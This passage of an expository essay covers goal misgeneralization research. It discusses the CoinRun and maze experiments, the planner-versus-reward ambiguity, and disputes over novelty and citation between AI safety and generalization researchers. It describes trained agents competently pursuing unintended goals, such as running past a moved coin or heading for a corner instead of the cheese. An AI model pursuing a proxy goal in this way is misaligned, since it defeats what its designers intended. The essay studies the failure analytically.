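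When training levels partly distinguish the intended goal from other goals, more training should help, because the intended goal earns more reward. In the game where the cheese usually sits on a dish, Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that training for much longer made domain randomization slightly more resistant to goal misgeneralization. In a fully ambiguous environment, more training gives the agent no new reason to prefer the intended goal, so the designers need different levels or a different inductive bias. Failure in a partly ambiguous environment is therefore harder to tell apart from unfinished learning, and is weaker evidence for a separate kind of failure.

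### Why the division might affect the remedy

The thought experiment by Ngo, Chan and Mindermann in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, in which better knowledge reduces one failure and increases the other, can be made more precise. The imagined agent has two learned models:

p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁), which predicts the next state from the current state and action

p(rₜ | sₜ), which predicts the reward in a state

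It uses the first to predict where a sequence of actions would lead, and the second to score the result. PlaNet, an existing agent, plans this way.

Suppose that such an agent is meant to find cheese in a maze, but its reward model favors the top right corner. The figures here are invented and assume that the cheese is never on the way to the corner. With a poor model of the maze, the agent reaches the corner in 40 percent of mazes and wanders aimlessly in the other 60 percent. It finds the cheese by chance in a third of those, or 20 percent of all mazes. With a better model, it reaches the corner in 95 percent and wanders in only 5 percent, so it gets the cheese in less than 2 percent. The better model almost eliminates capability failures but reduces the intended reward by more than nine-tenths.

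A researcher who looked only at the average return would conclude that the better model had made the agent worse at generalizing, and might discard that model. Watching the agent would lead them to keep it and correct the reward model instead.

This division is clean because the imagined agent stores its knowledge and its goal separately. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann say it is an open question to what extent networks without this separation plan towards goals internally.

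Even in agents that do plan, the two failures can overlap. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies agents that propose targets and then work out how to reach them. It calls the division "a sensible abstraction from a behavioral standpoint", but argues that one fix reduces both failures. An agent that better understands which targets it can reach will plan better and reject more of the bad ones. This prevents wrong goals only when the target is wrong because it is out of reach. It would not stop an agent from wrongly heading for the corner of a maze, because the corner is easy to reach.

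The boundary between lost skill and wrong goal is also unclear in language-model agents, which split a large request into many smaller targets. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) treats forming the right target as one of four capabilities, and lists settling on a simpler proxy as one way this capability fails. An agent that pursues the wrong target while still trying to complete the user's request has a wrong goal at the level of the subtask and a lack of skill at the level of the whole request.

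Abdel Sadek and colleagues agree that more capable agents could do more damage with a wrong goal. But they think greater capability could also help, because a more capable adversary in their method should be better at finding levels that expose the agent's mistakes.

### Whether a goal is only an observer's description

A skeptic could reject the distinction between lost skill and a wrong goal, on the grounds that a trained policy is only a function from observations to actions and that observers attribute a goal to it afterwards. On this view, reward fell because the policy received unfamiliar observations and produced actions that earned little. Distribution shift is the change in observations, and underspecification explains why training did not prevent the drop, since many functions fitted the training data equally well and training happened to produce this one.

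It is hard to find anyone who defends this entire position in print. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) comes closest, arguing that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, but it does not discuss goal misgeneralization. The other half of the position draws on *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020). Langosco and colleagues cite that paper for the idea that designers may need to supply extra information to choose between solutions that fit equally well, and they agree that their CoinRun and maze environments are underspecified. Shah and colleagues call goal misgeneralization a subproblem of robustness, whether one describes robustness in terms of distribution shift, underspecification or spurious correlations. The older terms therefore cover the new cases,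 and the remaining dispute is whether a narrower term is useful.

Some AI safety researchers also put less weight on goals. The post *Re-Define Intent Alignment?* contrasts Evan Hubinger's approach, which assumes that the most important catastrophic failures come from misaligned objectives, with a "generalization-focused" approach that relies less on that assumption.

Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether a mouse heading for a piece of cheese wants that piece, any cheese, or just relief from hunger. They also imagine a mouse that has learned to find cheese but is aware only of looking for something yellow. It is similarly hard to say what goal the yellow-line agents learned, since some of them seem to have relied on a single color channel, which matches neither "yellow" nor "line".

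Their experiment is less persuasive because it tested only raw weights, where goals are hard to detect. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two artificial tasks, and a classifier given only the weights could not tell which task a network had learned. They conclude that networks do not directly encode goals, but Mini and colleagues found activity inside a maze agent that followed the position of the cheese.

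A mathematical result by Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, is a more serious problem for anyone trying to divide skill from goal. They describe behavior as the output of a planner p applied to a reward R:

π = p(R)

An observer sees only the agent's policy π. For any reward, some planner turns that reward into π, even if it is just a planner that outputs π whatever the reward is. An agent that runs past the coin might have the goal of reaching the end wall and plan well, or have the goal of getting the coin and plan terribly. Its goal might even be to avoid the wall, if it always chooses the worst available action. Watching it in more levels would not rule out any of these explanations.

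Preferring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that reversing both the planner and the reward gives an explanation about as simple as the original, and that some absurd explanations are among the simplest. They were writing about how a machine might infer human preferences, but the proof that some planner always fits applies to any policy. An observer therefore cannot use behavior alone to divide a drop in reward into lost skill and wrong goal, and has to assume something about what competent planning looks like.

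Langosco and colleagues made such an assumption by modeling an agent as taking nearly the shortest route to its goal. Their figure of 0.9999 depends on this assumption, which is reasonable for an agent moving through a small grid. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, and infer that people must share assumptions of this kind. They do not conclude that talk of goals is meaningless.

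Researchers can also restrict what counts as a goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) points out that every policy maximizes some utility function if the function may reward exactly the actions the policy takes. Its proposed measure can leave out the system's actions and consider only other variables, such as states. This would rule out "press right in this frame" as a candidate goal but still allow "be at the right-hand end of the level".

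The best reply to the skeptic is that attributing a goal to an agent can predict behavior that the broader terms cannot. Knowing that CoinRun is underspecified is enough to expect trouble when the coin moves, but not to tell whether the agent will freeze, fall into a pit or run past the coin. If we also know that the agent heads right, we can predict its path through new levels. "Heads right" also fitted the agent's behavior at the permeable wall, where "reach the wall" would have been wrong. Brown and Young's scores for colored shapes similarly predicted most of their agents' preferences between unseen pairs. A goal may be an observer's description, but new levels can still prove it wrong. Rajcic and Søgaard are themselves open to using measures of goal-directedness as practical tools, provided that researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures only where they fit.

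## What was claimed as new, and how generalization researchers responded

The researchers who reported goal misgeneralization in 2021 and 2022 made several claims to be first. They changed the wording of these claims between versions, and some wordings are easier to defend than others.

### From forum post to conference paper

The project that moved the coin began at AI Safety Camp, a program that forms teams to do safety research. In the abstract of their 2021 paper, Koch and colleagues claimed "the first explicit empirical demonstrations" of objective robustness failures, their term at the time for goal misgeneralization. In a forum post on June 23, 2021, jbkjr and Langosco said more bluntly that nobody had yet demonstrated such a failure empirically.

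They credited the idea to *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and others, and said the problem might already seem obvious to many readers of the forum. Matthew Barnett had proposed the game with keys and chests in 2019. Rohin Shah, who later led the second team, commented under the post that it was good to see these experiments "finally" run.

jbkjr and Langosco most wanted the examples to convince machine learning researchers in general, "especially those who study OOD robustness" (OOD means out-of-distribution). They hoped CoinRun would make goal misgeneralization widely known, as a short video of CoastRunners had done for reward misspecification. In CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, an agent learned to circle and collect points instead of finishing the race.

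Koch and colleagues were more modest in the body of the 2021 preprint than in its abstract. They allowed that deep reinforcement learning practitioners might already know such failures were possible, but found that discussion of them as distinct from other kinds of failure was missing. They also expected that a better classification might one day replace theirs. An old anecdote about an agent pursuing the wrong goal might refute a claim to the first demonstration, but it would not refute the claim that these failures had lacked separate discussion.

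Langosco and colleagues presented the work at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2022 under its new title, having taken the term "goal misgeneralization" from Shah's team. In the 2023 revision, they claim "the first empirical demonstrations", without the word "explicit". They also write that earlier studies typically focused on capability failures and "largely failed to distinguish" them from goal misgeneralization, and that no previous academic work had focused on the latter.

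Dropping "explicit" makes the first of these claims stronger and easier to refute. An older paper that showed the behavior in passing would contradict it, but not the 2021 wording.

The claim that earlier studies focused on capability failures is also doubtful, because many of them reported only scores. It is more accurate to say that researchers did not distinguish the two failures, which is true even when nobody knows which one occurred. At the 2022 conference, the team's slides illustrated a capability failure with an agent that saw the game with altered contrast. Few of the older studies included such a comparison.

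Shah and colleagues made narrower claims. They offered a definition that does not require reinforcement learning and said they were the first to apply the idea to two further situations. In one, the agent's own behavior changes its surroundings, as when it cuts down all the trees. In the other, a language model learns a task from a few examples in its prompt.

Shah and colleagues credit Langosco and colleagues with demonstrating goal misgeneralization in reinforcement learning, but their appendix makes it harder to call those demonstrations the first of any kind. Alongside the classifiers that detected snow and rulers, it lists a widely criticized 2016 attempt to predict criminality from photographs of faces. Critics suggested that the people labeled as non-criminals were smiling in their pictures, so Shah and colleagues give "detect smiles" as the misgeneralized goal. They say they do not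 endorse such research. Langosco and colleagues can still claim the first demonstrations in reinforcement learning, where their definition applies.

### What the two teams cited

The 2021 preprint's 37 references include a report on a 2020 Procgen competition and OpenAI's work on the robot hand, but neither of the papers that introduced CoinRun and Procgen. Most of the related work it discusses comes from supervised learning and AI safety.

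By the time of the conference paper, David Krueger had joined as an author. He had already studied out-of-distribution generalization with Amy Zhang and others, and Zhang also co-wrote the survey by Kirk and colleagues. The references had grown to include that survey, the 2019 Procgen paper and the work by Peng and colleagues on randomizing a simulator's physics. The conference paper also cited a 2020 article on shortcut learning by Robert Geirhos and others.

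Langosco and colleagues also credited earlier researchers with parts of the idea. Satinder Singh and others observed in 2010 that an agent with limited experience or computing power often earns more of the true reward when it trains on a proxy reward. In inverse reinforcement learning, where a program infers a reward function from someone's behavior, researchers had long known that many reward functions can explain the same behavior. Langosco and colleagues described their result as a similar ambiguity in ordinary reinforcement learning, where the agent receives the reward directly.

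The table compares the references of their revised paper with those of the paper by Shah and colleagues.

| Earlier work | Cited by Langosco and colleagues | Cited by Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The 2018 CoinRun paper | No | Yes |
| The 2019 Procgen paper | Yes | Yes |
| The survey by Kirk and colleagues | Yes | No |
| Peng and colleagues on randomized physics | Yes | No |
| Geirhos and others on shortcut learning | Yes | No |
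| D'Amour and colleagues on underspecification | Yes | Yes |
| Hill and colleagues on word learning (2017) | No | No |
| Song and colleagues on observational overfitting | No | No |
| De Haan and colleagues on causal confusion | No | No |

The missing CoinRun citation is minor. In their conference slides, Langosco and colleagues credit the game to Karl Cobbe and others by citing the Procgen paper, which contains the version they modified.

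The last three rows are more relevant to the suspicion that AI safety researchers reinvented an older finding without citing it. Observational overfitting and causal confusion are the closest earlier accounts of why a policy comes to depend on the wrong feature, and mentioning them would have helped readers of either 2022 paper. But the agents in those studies mostly lost their skills, so although the omission leaves the papers' background incomplete, it doesn't show that someone had already made the same discovery.

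Neither team acknowledged the 2017 word-learning study, which is a more serious omission because the yellow-line maze has nearly the same design. This criticism does not apply to the moved coin, which had no counterpart in the 2017 study.

Specialists in generalization overlooked some of the same papers. The revised survey by Kirk and colleagues cites neither the 2017 study nor the one on causal confusion, although the latter is about imitation and so is further from the survey's subject. The survey does discuss observational overfitting. Langosco and colleagues cited the survey, and at least the revised version would have led them to that work.

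### A reply from a designer of Procgen

Jacob Hilton had helped design Procgen and led the 2020 study that noted that coins and end walls always appear together, and so was well placed to object if the results were not new. In a comment on the post by jbkjr and Langosco, Hilton praised the "clear and careful experiments" and agreed that the agent was best described as heading for the end of the level. Hilton did not dispute the claim that these were the first demonstrations.

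Most of the comment was about what happens inside the network. jbkjr and Langosco had found that the coin generally stopped raising the agent's predicted value when it was in an unusual place. Hilton suggested this could be because the lower layers responded less to a coin in an unfamiliar position, or because they detected it as before but the upper layers gave it less weight. Hilton expected a mixture of both and thought it would be interesting to check.

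Hilton also warned against taking pictures of a network's features too literally. Researchers often illustrate a feature with the images that activate it most strongly, so a feature that responds only slightly to coins may still have a coin in nearly every picture. In Hilton's own study, all the example images for one feature contained buzzsaws, but the feature often responded to platforms without buzzsaws. The 2020 evidence that the agent valued coins may therefore have looked stronger than it was.

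The comment shows that someone who knew the game and the network very well accepted the description of the behavior but disagreed about the mechanism. One friendly comment on a forum is weak evidence of what the whole field thought.

### The survey's silence

Kirk and colleagues first published their survey in November 2021, five months after the forum post, and revised it in January 2023. The revised version mentions neither goal misgeneralization nor objective robustness, and it cites neither team. It does cite work from 2022, and it thanks several people for pointing out missing references. Robert Kirk also gave feedback on the paper by Langosco and colleagues, so unfamiliarity with the work probably does not explain the omission.

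The survey's scope does not easily explain the omission either. Kirk and colleagues exclude theory, games with several learning agents, and methods that train further on the test levels, but the moved-coin test is none of these. They also list environments that were not designed to test generalization, such as Toybox, a set of adjustable Atari games, if researchers could adapt them for it. Still, the omission does not show that Kirk and colleagues rejected the distinction between lost skill and a wrong goal, and they give no argument against it.

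Several passages come close to describing goal misgeneralization. In their section on methods, Kirk and colleagues write that a policy learns to rely on features that change in the test, "and performance then suffers". This is true of the CoinRun agent, but it is also true of an agent that falls into the first pit, so the description does not distinguish pursuing the wrong goal from lacking the skill to play.

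They also discuss ways to learn *invariances*, meaning features that keep the same relation to the right action in every level. Koch and colleagues had suggested the same remedy in 2021. Kirk and colleagues state that it can work only if whatever changes between training and testing already varies among the training levels. The original CoinRun levels do not meet this condition.

The closest Kirk and colleagues come to separating skill from goal is in a passage on learning reward functions from human demonstrations. They identify two generalization problems. The learned reward function has to stay correct in new levels, and the policy trained on it has to perform well in them. If the reward function does not stay correct, the agent may competently pursue the wrong thing, but that would be reward misspecification. They do not consider that a policy trained on a correct reward might fail in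 a similar way.

The survey also discusses what makes a test fair, referring to the *principle of unchanged optimality* from a 2019 paper by Alex Irpan and Xingyou Song. The principle requires that a single policy be able to solve every level in a set. The moved-coin test meets this standard because going to the coin is right wherever it is, so a generalization researcher would have no reason to dismiss the test as impossible. The principle does not guarantee that training will find a policy that solves every level when a worse one earns the same reward.

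Kirk and colleagues also object to reporting generalization as a single number. They recommend several test sets, each with a different type of change, and a chart that shows the results side by side. If one of the changes were moving the coin, the chart would show a sharp drop in return. Researchers could see which change caused the drop, but not what the agent did instead.

In their survey, Kirk and colleagues argue that a policy which works in new settings without further training has an advantage in high-stakes uses, because people can verify or audit it once instead of after every update. But people auditing the original CoinRun agent on ordinary levels would have found almost nothing wrong.

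### Partial adoption

Other researchers who study generalization have used the distinction, though not always under the same name. They include the DeepMind team behind the partner-following agent (2022), Delfosse and colleagues in their work on Pong (2024), and Abdel Sadek and colleagues (2025). Others still use the older vocabulary. In 2025, for example, Zhou and colleagues described their robot arms' behavior as overfitting.
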